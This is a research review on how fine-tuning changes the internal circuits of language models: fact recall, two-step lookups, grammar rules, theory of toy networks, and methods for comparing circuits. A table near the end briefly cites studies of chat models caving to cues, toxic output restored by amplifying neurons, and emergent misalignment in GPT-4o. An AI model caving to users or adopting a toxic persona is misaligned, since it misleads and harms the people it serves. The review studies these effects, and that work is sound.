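The entropy H is 1.39 if four edges have equal scores, and 0.17 if one edge has 97% of the total and the others have 1% each. In all four models, H fell quickly at first and then more slowly. The turning point came at epoch 7 of 25 in GPT-2 small and at epoch 1 in the two largest models. Ou and colleagues call the first phase "formation" because the set of important edges is still changing, and the second "optimization" because the set is fairly stable while recall keeps improving.

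In GPT-2 small, the lists of edges found at four checkpoints were also each run with the weights from every stage of training. No list improved during the formation phase, before the turning point, but all of them improved during the optimization phase after it, including the list from the start of training. The two lists from after the turning point ended up 54% better on average than the two earlier ones. The new edges therefore helped with the new facts, but edges that already mattered at the start also carried some of them.

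Mover heads, the attention heads that read an attribute from the subject's name, rose from nearly zero as a share of the circuit during formation. But Ou and colleagues classified a head as a mover only if the subject's name contributed over ten times as much to its effect on the output as the words for the relation ("works for the company of"). Before training, the model has no employer stored for Liora Driscoll, so even a head that reads the employers of real people would probably fail this test. The rise could therefore mean that existing heads began to pass the test once the model had stored the new facts. Testing the same heads on facts that the base model already knew would help settle this.

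Other results are mixed. A circuit found using facts that appeared only once in training worked about as well on frequent facts as the circuit found using those frequent facts. This suggests that the model retrieves both kinds of fact by the same route but stores some facts better than others. However, training GPT-2 small on a second set of biographies changed more than 60% of the circuit's edges. That is a large change for a stable route, even though edge rankings are noisy.

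Swapping weights instead of activations could help locate what fine-tuning changed. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* (2025) describes running a pretrained model with the fine-tuned weights for chosen components at chosen tokens, and distinguishes an "enrichment" pathway from a "recall" pathway for new facts. When the researchers fine-tuned less aggressively, each pathway was less accurate on its own, so where a fact seems to be stored depends partly on the training recipe.

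### Facts that a two-step question can't reach

A model can recall a new fact and still fail to use it. Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, fine-tuned models on facts from a biomedical and an academic database. One pair of training questions was "Which gene or protein is expressed in embryo?" (IGFBP3) and "Which drug targets the gene or protein IGFBP3?" (Mecasermin). The test question was "Which drug targets the genes or proteins that are expressed in embryo?" To answer it directly, the model has to find IGFBP3 internally and then look up its drug.

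The six base models correctly answered only 3.8% to 6.0% of the single-fact questions, so nearly all the facts were new to them. After LoRA training on 1,000 facts, the models correctly answered at least 97% of these questions but only 5% to 18% of the two-step ones.

To find out whether the missing information was inside the model, Dai and colleagues used self-patching:

1. Run the fine-tuned model on the two-step question and save the residual stream at "embryo" after every layer.
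2. Run the same model on the same question, but overwrite the stream at "embryo" after one layer, say the 18th, with the saved stream from another, say the 27th.
3. Let the remaining layers compute the answer.
4. Repeat this for every pair of layers.

The patch adds nothing from outside the model. If the answer becomes correct, the model already held useful information at "embryo", but at a depth where the rest of the computation didn't use it. These are the results on the biomedical facts:

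| Model | Single facts | Two-step questions | Two-step, with written reasoning | Two-step, patched from an unrelated question | Two-step, self-patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 99.8% | 7.8% | 13.2% | 15.0% | 44.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 99.7% | 11.4% | 28.8% | 18.4% | 54.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.6% | 12.4% | 39.0% | 19.4% | 50.4% |

The most effective patches copied either a late or an early layer into a middle one. Copying a late layer can help because a transformer runs its layers in order. If IGFBP3 only becomes available at "embryo" in a late layer, the middle layers that could have looked up its drug have already run. Dai and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning stored the facts in layers that don't feed the model's reasoning circuits.

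The self-patching scores overstate the effect. A question counts as solved if any pair of layers gives the right answer, and Qwen2.5-3B's 36 layers make 1,296 pairs. The control with an unrelated question always patched into the same layer, so it had only 36 chances. A better control patched at a random token. On questions that Qwen2.5-7B had failed, this recovered 14%, compared with 64% for patching at the entity ("embryo" in the example).

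Copying a late state into a middle layer also lets the network run the layers in between a second time, so some of the gain may come from extra computation rather than from moving a stored fact. Written reasoning also adds computation, and it brought Qwen2.5-7B most of the way to its self-patched score without using the correct answer to choose a patch.

Dai and colleagues added a training loss that pulls the entity's vector halfway through the network towards its vector at three quarters of the depth. Accuracy on two-step questions rose from 9.6% to 18.7% in Qwen2.5-3B and from 8.9% to 10.6% in Llama-3.2-1B, while recall of the single facts stayed near 98%. This is cleaner evidence than patching that the depth at which a fact becomes available matters, because the trained model needs no patching afterwards. Both models still got most two-step questions wrong.

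Sometimes ordinary fine-tuning made the connection by itself. When the researchers trained LoRA models only on the facts needed for one question, the models learned the facts after about 10 epochs, and roughly a third could reliably answer the two-step question about five or six epochs later. The researchers scanned 26 of these successful runs, all with Llama-3.1-8B. When the model had just learned the facts, at least one patch produced the full answer in 73% of the runs, while the unpatched model answered correctly in 12%. The model therefore stored the content before it could use it.

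That looks like recombination if the base model already had a circuit for two-step lookups. Dai and colleagues assume it did, but they didn't measure how well the base models answered two-step questions about facts from pretraining.

A model can learn facts in pretraining and still be unable to answer questions about them after fine-tuning. In *Physics of Language Models* (2023), a model learned invented biographies with over 99% accuracy. After fine-tuning on questions about half of the people, it still answered almost no questions about the other half correctly. Augmenting the biographies in the pretraining data improved its accuracy on that half. *Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers* (2025) gives a theoretical version of the result. Fine-tuning can make stored facts available without revisiting each one, but only if its examples cover enough of the ways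 the pretraining text expressed the relations.

### Arbitrary labels on old categories

Some new content generalizes at once because it attaches to a category that the model already represents. In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) took relations that a model knows, such as the continent of a city, and gave each answer a random label. For example, if Europe's label is "crab" and Asia's is "zebra", then Paris gets "crab" and Tokyo gets "zebra". They presented the labels as emblems in a novel so that they wouldn't contradict real facts. They fine-tuned the model on the labels of some places, without mentioning continents, and then asked it for the labels of places it hadn't seen in training.

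A model that has learned "Paris, crab" can get Munich right only by using something the two cities share. Mehri and Schütze predicted that accuracy on unseen subjects like Munich would depend on how easily a linear probe could read the original answer from the base model's activations. Across 70 relations in each of 11 models, the probe's accuracy before fine-tuning correlated with the model's accuracy on unseen subjects afterwards (0.87 to 0.92, where 1 is a perfect correlation). The correlation was still 0.70 to 0.82 after they controlled for how well the base model recalled the relation, how common its subjects were in pretraining text, and the numbers of answers and training subjects.

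Every model learned all of its training labels, including those for relations that generalized badly, so it must have stored many of the labels for those relations more or less one by one. The successful cases look like recombination, because fine-tuning adds a new link from Europe to "crab" but uses an existing grouping of European cities. The evidence is correlational, since nobody changed how readable a relation was and then repeated the fine-tuning.

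The model's mistakes support the same account. If it gave Munich the zebra, it was treating Munich as an Asian city. Mehri and Schütze translated wrong labels back into the answers they stood for, and these answers appeared more often among the probe's top guesses than among the base model's own top answers.

### Redrawing one rule book of a grammar

The emblem experiment changes only the last step, from a category to its label. An appendix to *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* describes an experiment that changes the middle of the computation. This experiment replaces the grammar's rules at one level with new ones, whereas the paper's main experiments delete rules.

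The rule book for each level holds 144 rules, six for each of the 24 symbols. The researchers redrew one level's book at random and left the other three unchanged. There are 576 possible pairs, so each old rule had a 6 in 576 chance of being drawn again, and on average only one or two of the 144 survive. The base model therefore can't have learned the new book before fine-tuning, which ran for 1.25 million steps.

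After an initial adjustment, the model's loss settled near that of an ideal predictor with a shorter memory:

| Redrawn book | Earlier tokens the matching predictor can use |
|---|---|
| Level 4 (top) | 7 |
| Level 3 | 3 |
| Level 2 | 1 |
| Level 1 (bottom) | None, about the same as random guessing |

The three lowest levels can use at most seven tokens of context, so the model kept its knowledge of the books below the change. It could no longer use the books above the change, even though these had not changed. To apply a higher book, the network first has to work out which symbols the text stands for, and redrawing the book had changed that step.

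The loss then fell in stages, one level after another, as it had in pretraining. The lower the redrawn book, the more levels the model had to relearn and the longer it took. This relearning was much slower than the initial adjustment.

The researchers also swapped one hidden symbol for another, regenerated the text below it, and compared the network's vectors before and after. If the vectors are the same, the network is ignoring that symbol. The vectors became nearly identical for the symbols that the redrawn book combines and for those higher up, then diverged again as the loss fell. The test used sequences from the new grammar, so it can't show whether the old representations were gone.

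Fine-tuning clearly stored new rules here, and the network had to build new associations between symbols. It is less clear whether it also rebuilt the higher levels from scratch. The unchanged books might have made relearning faster. Comparing the fine-tuned network with a fresh one trained on the redrawn grammar would test this. The overall procedure stayed the same, since the network still had to group tokens into symbols and symbols into larger ones.

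### Evidence for new algorithms

Permutation tracking is a better candidate for a new algorithm. In this task, a model reads a series of actions that rearrange some objects and gives the final order. According to *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025), models trained or fine-tuned on this task learn one of two procedures. In the first, successive layers combine neighbouring actions, so that eight actions, for example, become four, then two, then one. In the second, early layers work out whether the number of swaps is even or odd. With five objects, this rules out 60 of the 120 possible orders, and later layers find the right one by combining actions.

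Models that learned the first procedure tended to generalize better and learn faster. A model's architecture and pretraining partly determined which procedure it learned. Pretraining may have supplied some of the first procedure's steps, so the procedure may not be entirely new. Patching the partial results in the base model could show whether the combining step was already there.

The strongest candidate for a new circuit built by fine-tuning is still in the letter-counting model that Jain and colleagues compiled from a program they wrote, though fine-tuning may have kept some of the model's old counting steps.

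## What decides whether a mechanism is reused or replaced

Arithmetic training left most of Llama's box-tracking circuit in place, while changing one level of a grammar's rules forced a model to relearn the levels above it. These cases differ most plainly in how much the old mechanisms overlapped with the new task. The old circuit could already do most of the box task, but no old mechanism could apply rules that didn't exist before fine-tuning. Overlap doesn't explain every case, though. Some of Jain and colleagues' models could already count b's but stopped when a shortcut fitted every training string. How a model is trained also matters, and researchers have worked out how training and overlap interact in networks simple enough to solve mathematically.

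### A network simple enough to solve

Lippl and Lindsey (2023), in *Inductive biases of multi-task learning and finetuning*, studied diagonal linear networks. Such a network multiplies each input feature x_d by a hidden weight w_d and an output weight v_d, then adds up the results:

f(x) = Σ b_d x_d, where b_d = v_d w_d

(Each feature really has two such pairs of weights, one for positive coefficients and one for negative ones.) Pretraining starts from weights close to zero and fits one task. The researchers then reset the output weights to a fixed size γ, much like replacing the head of an image classifier. They train on a second task until the network fits it exactly.

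Many sets of coefficients usually fit the second task's data. For very small training steps, Lippl and Lindsey proved that training ends at the set with the lowest penalty

P = Σ A_d · q(2b_d / A_d), with A_d = |a_d| + γ²

q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z · arcsinh(z/2)

The coefficient of feature d is a_d after pretraining and b_d after fine-tuning. The value of a_d gives the feature a head start in fine-tuning. The gradient for each output weight is proportional to the hidden weight it multiplies, and the gradient for that hidden weight is proportional to the output weight. A feature with a large hidden weight from pretraining therefore changes faster than one that pretraining ignored.

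The size of b_d relative to A_d determines the shape of the penalty. If b_d is much smaller than A_d, the penalty is about b_d²/A_d. Splitting a coefficient between two similar features then halves the penalty, so the network spreads its weight over many features. If b_d is much larger than A_d, the penalty is roughly proportional to |b_d|. Splitting then barely reduces the penalty, and the network ends up using few features.

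### One example, three features and four regimes

Suppose pretraining gave features 1 and 2 a coefficient of 1 each and feature 3 a coefficient of 0. With γ² = 0.001, the head starts are 1.001, 1.001 and 0.001. The only fine-tuning example is x = (1, 0.5, 1.5), with answer 1. Getting the answer from feature 1 alone carries a penalty of 0.93, compared with 8.26 for feature 3 alone, even though feature 3 is stronger in this example.

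The cheapest solution mixes the features according to

b_d = A_d · sinh(μx_d)

where μ is the number that makes the output equal 1. Multiplying every weight by a factor before fine-tuning multiplies each A_d by the square of that factor, which changes the solution:

| Before fine-tuning | Feature 1 (old) | Feature 2 (old) | Feature 3 (unused) | Regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the weights | 0.81 | 0.38 | 0.00 | Lazy, depends on pretraining |
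| Multiply all weights by 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.07 | 0.01 | Nested feature selection |
| Multiply all weights by 0.00001 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.65 | Rich, independent of pretraining |
| Reset output weights to 10 instead | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.43 | Lazy, independent of pretraining |

In a lazy regime, training hardly changes the features and mostly changes their coefficients. In a rich regime, the hidden weights change substantially and the network comes to rely on a few features. Lippl and Lindsey identified an intermediate regime, nested feature selection, in which the network relies on a small subset of its existing features. In the last row, the large output weights give every feature nearly the same initial advantage, so the coefficients follow the sizes of the inputs and pretraining has almost no effect.

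Reliance on old features and selectivity among them trade off against each other. When γ is zero and a feature has a coefficient of 1 both before and after fine-tuning, raising its new coefficient by 1% raises its penalty by about 1.89%, while raising its pretrained coefficient by 1% lowers the penalty by 0.89%. If all weights shrink to a tenth, these percentages become 1.23% and 0.23%. The penalty is then closer to proportional to the new coefficient, which favours using fewer features, but pretraining has less influence. Lippl and Lindsey proved that the two percentages always differ by 1.

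### Which regime suits which task

Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, extended the result to networks whose weights start pretraining at any size. In their derivation, the head start becomes

A_d = c(1 + λ)(1 + √(1 + (a_d/c)²)) + γ²

The absolute scale c measures how large the weights are at the start of pretraining. The relative scale λ describes how that scale is split between layers, from −1 (all in the output weights) to 1 (all in the hidden weights). When c is tiny, the formula reduces to (1 + λ)|a_d| + γ², so λ sets how much pretraining matters. When λ is near −1, pretraining can fit its task almost perfectly and still leave nothing for fine-tuning to reuse, because the learned coefficients are in the output weights, which the researcher then resets.

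Anguita and colleagues used the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that isn't fully rigorous, to calculate how well the fine-tuned network generalises. Simulations agreed with the calculations. The best regime depended on how the tasks overlap:

- When the new task used none of the features from pretraining, the regime closest to rich and pretraining-independent did best.
- When both tasks used the same features, the lazy, pretraining-dependent regime did best.
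- When the new task used a subset of the old features, the intermediate regime did best. (Lippl and Lindsey's nested feature selection is a case of this regime, which Anguita and colleagues call rich and pretraining-dependent.)

The three-feature example follows the same pattern. If the right coefficients are 2/3 for both old features, keeping the weights comes closest. If only feature 1 matters, multiplying them by 0.1 is nearly perfect, and if only feature 3 matters, the smallest weights work best.

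Reuse also depends on good pretraining. When the network was pretrained on too little data to recover the first task exactly, a negative λ could help even with complete overlap, because the network had to correct its old features as well as reuse them.

In this theory, a "new feature" is an input that pretraining ignored and the network starts using during fine-tuning. The network can't compute a new function of several inputs, so the theory predicts when fine-tuning will go beyond the old features but not when it will build a circuit.

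### From the toy model to deeper networks

Lippl and Lindsey also analysed networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, which output zero for negative inputs. They couldn't derive where ordinary training ends, so they assumed it ends at the solution that changes the weights least, and calculated that solution. Under this assumption, a neuron can be reused even if its direction has to turn a little. In simulations, fine-tuning benefited from features with a cosine similarity of 0.9 to the old ones, provided that the new task needed them at a similar strength. Nested selection appeared without any rescaling, although they had noticed this before they derived the penalty.

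Lippl and Lindsey pretrained a ResNet-18 on 98 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, and fine-tuned it to distinguish the other two. Shrinking all weights before fine-tuning improved accuracy. After fine-tuning, the network's representations occupied fewer dimensions, nearly all of them shared with the pretrained network, as expected under nested selection. In a vision transformer, rescaling the weights in either direction reduced accuracy. They suggest that the transformer was already in the nested regime, but their theory can't predict which architectures will be.

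Anguita and colleagues repeated the ResNet experiment with fifty random choices of the two classes. Fine-tuning improved when pretraining started with smaller weights, either in the early layers or overall, in line with the theory. The ranking of individual settings was not always consistent, and the researchers didn't control how many features the tasks shared.

Nobody has tested these predictions on the language models whose circuits researchers have traced. The theory also depends on resetting the output layer, which ordinary fine-tuning of a language model does not do.

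### The order in which a model learned its tasks

Both theories treat features as separate, so changing one does not affect the others. But two tasks in a transformer may share components, and fine-tuning on one can then damage the other. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (Bruijns, Rubruck et al., 2026) found that the order of the pretraining data can determine whether two tasks share a circuit.

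In one experiment, two-layer transformers were trained to copy either the first or the last token of a short string. Four examples in the prompt showed which rule applied. In the balanced curriculum, half of the prompts used each rule throughout training. In the imbalanced curriculum, 90% used the copy-last rule at first, and that share fell steadily to 50%.

All 100 models trained on the imbalanced curriculum learned to apply both rules to new strings, but only 22 of the 100 balanced ones did. The researchers therefore compared fine-tuning in the 100 imbalanced models with fine-tuning in those 22. Removing the second layer's attention block showed how differently the two groups worked:

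| Accuracy without second-layer attention | Copy-first | Copy-last |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced pretraining | 51.9% | 42.9% |
| Imbalanced pretraining | 2.1% | 99.1% |

The balanced models depended on this block for both tasks. The imbalanced models needed it only for copy-first and did copy-last mainly through the MLP block.

The researchers then fine-tuned each model to refuse one of the tasks, and used 10% of the training examples to show that it should keep doing the other. The imbalanced models learned this with few mistaken refusals, while the balanced models also refused many prompts for the task they were meant to keep, especially early in fine-tuning. Patching the fine-tuned models showed that refusal depended on the components that had mattered most for the tasks before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning reused the old circuits in both groups, and the curriculum determined how much the models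 also used those circuits for other tasks.

A second experiment used invented biographies with rules such as "if the name is Bob, the job is builder". Rule-breaking sentences made up 40% of the balanced models' data throughout pretraining, while their share of the imbalanced models' data rose from 5% to 80%. After fine-tuning only on rule-following sentences, both groups almost never broke the rules in ordinary output. But prompts designed to trigger a rule produced more violations in the balanced models, so pretraining had left a difference that ordinary output didn't show.

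These are small models with two competing tasks, and nobody knows whether the effect also occurs in a language model that learns thousands of skills at once. But the evidence is better than a single comparison of curricula, because the link between sharing and mistaken refusals held across a range of training settings, including rare ones in which a balanced curriculum also produced specialised circuits.

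### Supervised training and reinforcement learning

Several earlier results suggest that reinforcement learning reuses more than supervised training does. Steering vectors closed most of the gap between base models and models trained by reinforcement learning, but little of the gap between base models and distilled models. Reinforcement learning also added fewer attention heads to the circuit of a small mathematics model than supervised training did, though it used a far lower learning rate.

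Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, compared circuits in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct before and after training it on science questions. They found each circuit by learning which attention heads to swap between pairs of prompts. The original circuit had 297 heads. After supervised training, the circuit had about 265 heads and kept 52% of the original ones. After reinforcement learning, it had about 296 and kept 68%. In the runs that scored highest on the science questions, the circuit kept 59.0% of the original heads after two epochs of supervised training and 72.5% after two epochs of reinforcement learning.

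The supervised figure of 52% is barely above chance. The original circuit contains just over half of the model's 576 heads, and 265 heads chosen at random would include about 46% of it. The 68% figure is further above chance, since 296 random heads would include about 51%. Either supervised training reorganised most of the circuit, or the search finds a different half of the heads each time. Searching the same model twice would have distinguished these explanations.

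The two methods being compared also aren't independent. According to the paper's description of its methods, reinforcement learning started from the supervised model. Some heads that had dropped out of the circuit must therefore have returned, unless the circuit searches simply varied. Rojas Nunez and colleagues also report that models trained with reinforcement learning sometimes learned the new task less well, and a model that learns less would be expected to change less.

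The version trained by reinforcement learning retained more of its earlier abilities than the supervised version did, even though its output probabilities were further from the original model's. This weakens the simple explanation that it retained more because its outputs changed less. Smaller changes in output don't guarantee smaller changes inside the model.

### Predicting the fine-tuned circuit

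If the conditions above really determine the outcome, it should be possible to predict the tuned circuit before training. Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Static Interpretability*, tried this with Mistral-7B. They first ran a tiny trial of fine-tuning, on 1% of the data at 1% of the usual learning rate, to find the direction in which the weights begin to move. Then they extrapolated:

score after tuning ≈ score now + ½ [S(θ) + S(θ + KΔθ)] · KΔθ

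The score estimates how much a component matters to the task. θ is the base model's weights, Δθ is their change during the trial run, S is the gradient of the score with respect to the weights, and K sets how far to extend the trial step. The results are averages over ten values of K.

On four simple language tasks, the base model's 50 highest-scoring components included 18% to 24% of the top 50 in the fully fine-tuned model. The top 50 after the trial run included 18% to 22%. The extrapolated top 50 included 28% to 36%, so it still missed about two thirds.

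The base model already handled sentences like the one about John and Mary fairly well, so its low overlap on them is surprising. Only 20% of its top components stayed at the top, whereas fine-tuning GPT-2 small on such sentences mainly strengthened its original heads. But a ranking can change a lot while the components keep the same functions, and Chen and colleagues ranked individual weight matrices, not their functions.

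They also found a rough measure of overlap between the old model and the new task. For tasks the base model did fairly well, the best predictions used K between 0 and 10. For arithmetic and true-or-false logic, where its accuracy was near zero, values from 10 to 80 worked. They take this to mean that a missing mechanism requires larger changes to the weights. However, guessing would score 50% on the true-or-false questions and 14% on the arithmetic questions, which had seven options, so an accuracy near zero suggests that the base model wasn't answering in the required format. Part of the distance may therefore reflect learning the format.

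Predictions were more useful for deciding where to train. When Chen and colleagues gave larger LoRA corrections to the components they predicted would matter, accuracy on sums with two to five digits reached 100%. The base model's ranking gave 83.5% and a random ranking 76.4%. The trial run's ranking reached 99.6%, so extrapolation added little here, though its advantage grew on harder sums. Choosing a good range for K also required a model that had already been fully fine-tuned, which weakens the claim that the method predicts the result in advance.

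### Conditions that interact

The effects of learning rate, training length and data can't be judged separately. In the counting experiments, for example, a higher learning rate helped models avoid the shortcut only if some training strings contradicted it.

In the grammar experiments, a lower learning rate delayed the loss of the old representations much more than it delayed the suppression of the old rules. Two runs with the same product of learning rate and steps would therefore suppress the old rules about equally, but the run with the higher learning rate would lose more of the old representations. Reports of "light" fine-tuning should state both the learning rate and the number of steps.

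Weight decay can pull weights towards their pretrained values or, more commonly, towards zero. In the grammar model, decay towards the pretrained weights preserved the old representations but left suppression unchanged. The effect of ordinary weight decay on reuse has mostly been inferred. Shrinking a diagonal network's weights before fine-tuning moves it towards using fewer features and eventually away from pretraining, but this differs from applying decay during fine-tuning, and large models often normalise their activations in ways that cancel changes of scale.

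The table gives the direction of each effect and the best evidence for it. "Large" means language models with at least a billion parameters.

| Condition | Direction of effect | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained features suit the new task | More reuse | Proved in toy models, shown in small ones; seen in large ones, mostly as correlations |
| Lower learning rate | Smaller changes to old mechanisms; old representations last longer | Shown in small models |
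| Longer training | Old behaviour disappears first, old representations later | Shown in small models |
| Pull towards pretrained weights | Keeps old representations but not old behaviour | Shown in small models |
| Ordinary weight decay | Unclear | Indirect inference from toy models |
| Smaller weights before fine-tuning | Fewer old features used; with extreme shrinking, little reuse | Proved in toy models; mixed results in small image networks |
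| Random new head | Distorts old features | Proved in toy models, shown in image classifiers |
| Shortcut in the training data | Reuse of an old mechanism that fits only the training examples | Shown in small models |
| Pretraining tasks introduced unevenly | Separate circuits and more selective fine-tuning | Shown in small models |
| Reinforcement learning instead of supervised training | More reuse | Seen in large models, but confounded by learning rate, starting point and how much the model learned |

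## When two circuits count as the same

Whether fine-tuning reused a circuit also depends on what "the same circuit" means. Researchers have used at least four criteria, often without saying which:

- *Same components*: the same attention heads and MLP blocks matter for the task.
- *Same connections*: the same edges between them matter.
- *Same function per component*: each component does the same job in both models, such as carrying the position of an entry.
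- *Same algorithm*: both models go through the same steps from input to answer, whichever components carry them out.

Two circuits can count as the same by one criterion and different by another. Suppose fine-tuning swaps the functions of two attention heads in a shop's AI assistant, so the head that detected the customer's tone now looks up the order number, and vice versa. The components and the algorithm are the same as before, but each head has a different function.

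### The main cases, criterion by criterion

Each entry compares a fine-tuned model with its base model and gives the main reason for the verdict.

| Case | Same components? | Same connections? | Same function per component? | Same algorithm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box tracking after arithmetic training | Partly: 54 of 72 nodes recur in a larger circuit | Untested: nobody compared edge strengths | Mostly: the head groups carry the same information | Yes, if described broadly: find the entry, copy its object |
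| Arithmetic in Pythia | Mostly: nodes changed more slowly than edges | Partly: many edges changed, but so might repeated searches | Untested: nobody checked what each node does | Untested: nobody identified one |
| Compiled counter that learned the shortcut | Yes: the same head selects letters | Nearly: removing one weight restored much of the old count | Yes: the head still selects a's | No: it counts a's, then adds 1 |
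| Compiled counter that learned to count b's | Yes: the same head selects letters | Untested: nobody patched between the models | No: the head now attends to b's as well | Probably: select letters, then count them |
| Toxicity after DPO | Yes: the toxic neurons remain | Nearly: the weights hardly changed direction | Yes: seven amplified neurons restored the abuse | Nearly: many small shifts add an offset |
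| Cue-following in chat models | Partly: six heads explain half the caving in a prompted base model | Mostly untested: one test, in one small model | Yes: base weights in those heads left caving unchanged | Probably: base models cave in plain text |
| Backtracking after distillation | Untested: researchers found a direction, not components | No: only the distilled model acts on the direction | Partly: the base model's direction steers the distilled model | No: steering never made the base model backtrack |
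| Emergent misalignment in GPT-4o | Untested: researchers compared features, not components | Untested: nobody traced what reads the features | Mostly: the toxic persona feature also works in the original model | Unclear: choosing a character doesn't explain all the behaviour |

Only the toxicity case comes close to meeting all four criteria. Of the two counting models, the shortcut model keeps the head's function but changes the algorithm, while the model that learned to count b's changes the head's function and probably keeps the algorithm. The model counting b's is the strongest candidate for a new circuit, but anyone who compared only lists of components, or loose descriptions of the procedure, would conclude that it had reused its old one.

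The gaps matter too. Half of the cases have little or no evidence about connections, although recombination is a claim about connections.

The algorithm criterion is easier to meet when the algorithm is described more loosely. Sun and Toneva (2026) formalize this in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, where every circuit that fits a description counts as an implementation of it, and more abstract descriptions have more varied implementations. At the extreme, the description "this model turns these inputs into these outputs" fits any circuit that gives the right answers. The broad description of box tracking has a milder version of this problem.

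### How stable circuits are without fine-tuning

Comparing circuits before and after fine-tuning requires a baseline for how much they differ when the model is unchanged. Repeated searches of one unchanged GPT-2 found circuits with few edges in common, but the instability depends on the size of the parts. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) studied six tasks in five language models. They extracted a circuit for each of 1,000 examples of a task, keeping the top 10% of nodes, and defined the task's circuit as the nodes that appeared for at least half of the examples.

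They measured two things. Consistency is the share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. Specificity is how much more accuracy a task loses when the researchers ablate its own circuit instead of another task's. These are the results with EAP-IG, the gradient-based search that several fine-tuning studies use:

| Nodes | Consistency (median) | Extra loss from ablating the task's own circuit |
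|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Individual MLP neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 points |

Circuits of whole components are stable but hardly specific to the task, while circuits of neurons are specific but share few neurons from one example to the next. Replacing the ablated outputs with their average instead of zero led to the same conclusions.

Li and Subramani found that circuits differed more between search methods than between tasks. They measured overlap by the Jaccard index, the number of nodes two circuits share divided by the number of distinct nodes in the two combined. For whole components, the circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks had an average index of 0.56, while the circuits that EAP-IG and relevance patching found for the same task had an index of only 0.23. If the circuits in each pair are equally large, they share about 72% of their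 components in the first case and 37% in the second.

A large overlap between a base model's circuit and its fine-tuned version's is therefore weak evidence of reuse unless it exceeds the overlap between unrelated tasks. In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 of the 17 components shared by all six tasks' circuits were MLP blocks. Park and colleagues found that every MLP block in their mathematics model's circuit stayed there after distillation, but unrelated tasks in one model might well share those blocks too. Lists of attention heads, such as those for box tracking, are less affected by this problem.

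One behaviour can also have several valid circuits in the same weights. *Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) cites work that reached this conclusion and tests every subset of the edges in 19 circuits with at most 13 edges. In eight of these circuits, a smaller subset also performed the task acceptably, and in the most extreme case 3 of 12 edges were enough. Both the 12-edge circuit and the 3-edge circuit are faithful descriptions of that model. If one search had found the 12-edge circuit before fine-tuning and another had found the 3-edge circuit afterwards, the circuit would seem to have shrunk by three quarters.

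### Why a change of size is weak evidence

Senthil Kumar's main experiment trained models to perform a task using fewer edges. In each round, the procedure ranks the edges, cuts the weakest, and trains a LoRA correction so that the remaining circuit reproduces the original model's output probabilities. It keeps the cut only if accuracy on the task and general language ability stay within 5% of their old levels.

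Senthil Kumar applied this to four simple tasks in eight models. The final circuits were on average 8.1 times smaller than those EAP-IG found in the unchanged models. They gave the same answer as the original model on a median of 96.5% of test examples, and nearly all their edges already ranked highly in the original. A circuit can therefore shrink greatly while the model's behaviour on the task hardly changes.

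Ordinary fine-tuning has a weaker version of this effect. After a standard LoRA run on the same tasks, the same search returned circuits about half the size of those in the unchanged models. If a circuit halves after fine-tuning, that might be the usual effect of training on the task, so it doesn't show that the model learned a more efficient mechanism.

Growth in circuit size needs the same caution, because it can come from the size limit researchers set, as it partly did in the larger box-tracking circuits.

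Testing what the components do gives better evidence. On sentences like the one about John and Mary, Senthil Kumar swapped the signal that steers GPT-2 away from the repeated name and checked whether the model's answer changed as expected from the published account of the circuit. The answer changed as expected in 93% of cases in the condensed circuit, compared with 64.5% in the unmodified model. The condensed circuit still used the signal as expected, and other parts of the network interfered with it less.

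### Comparing algorithms without describing them

Sun and Toneva propose a test of whether two models share an algorithm that doesn't require anyone to work out what the algorithm is. If they do, a model should be about as similar to the other model as to altered versions of itself. The test has four steps:

1. Make variants of each model by altering components outside its circuit, which should leave the algorithm unchanged.
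2. Measure the distance between two networks by how badly a linear map turns the activations of one into those of the other.
3. Check whether a version of the first model is closer to another variant of itself than to the second model. Do the same for the second model.
4. Repeat this n times and let s be the number of comparisons in which the model's own variant was closer.

The score is

congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

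Each round has two comparisons. If the results are like coin flips, s/n is 1 and congruity is 1. If a model's own variant is always closer, s/n is 2 and congruity is 0. If it is closer in 18 of the 20 comparisons over ten rounds, congruity is 0.2.

Sun and Toneva first tried this on small transformers that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six programs for the task, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 variants of each. Congruity between the sorting and counting programs averaged 0.01. They then compared GPT-2 models with the Pythia family on the John and Mary task, for which earlier studies had found different circuits in the two families. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them, although two Pythia models resembled GPT-2 models more than expected.

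They didn't compare a base model with a fine-tuned version, where the score would be harder to interpret. A fine-tuned model inherits most of its parent's representations, so it might score high even after learning a new final step. It might also score low if training shifted all its activations slightly but left the algorithm unchanged. The compiled letter counters would be good for calibrating the test, because researchers know what the base model computes.

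### Moving weights between checkpoints

Cross-model activation patching, which located the improved steps in box tracking, finds where a fine-tuned signal takes effect. That can be far from the weights that training changed. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, copy weights instead of activations. They studied instructions such as writing the whole answer in capital letters:

1. In the tuned model, average the difference between activations with and without the instruction. This gives a direction that represents the instruction.
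2. Give the instruction to both models and measure how similar each one's activation is to that direction.
3. Copy the weights of one head or one neuron from the tuned model into the base model, and leave everything else alone.
4. Run the base model again on the same prompt and compute the share of the gap that the copied weights close:

share = (patched − base) / (tuned − base)

If the similarity is 0.2 in the base model, 0.7 in the tuned model and 0.3 after copying the component, the copy closes 20% of the gap.

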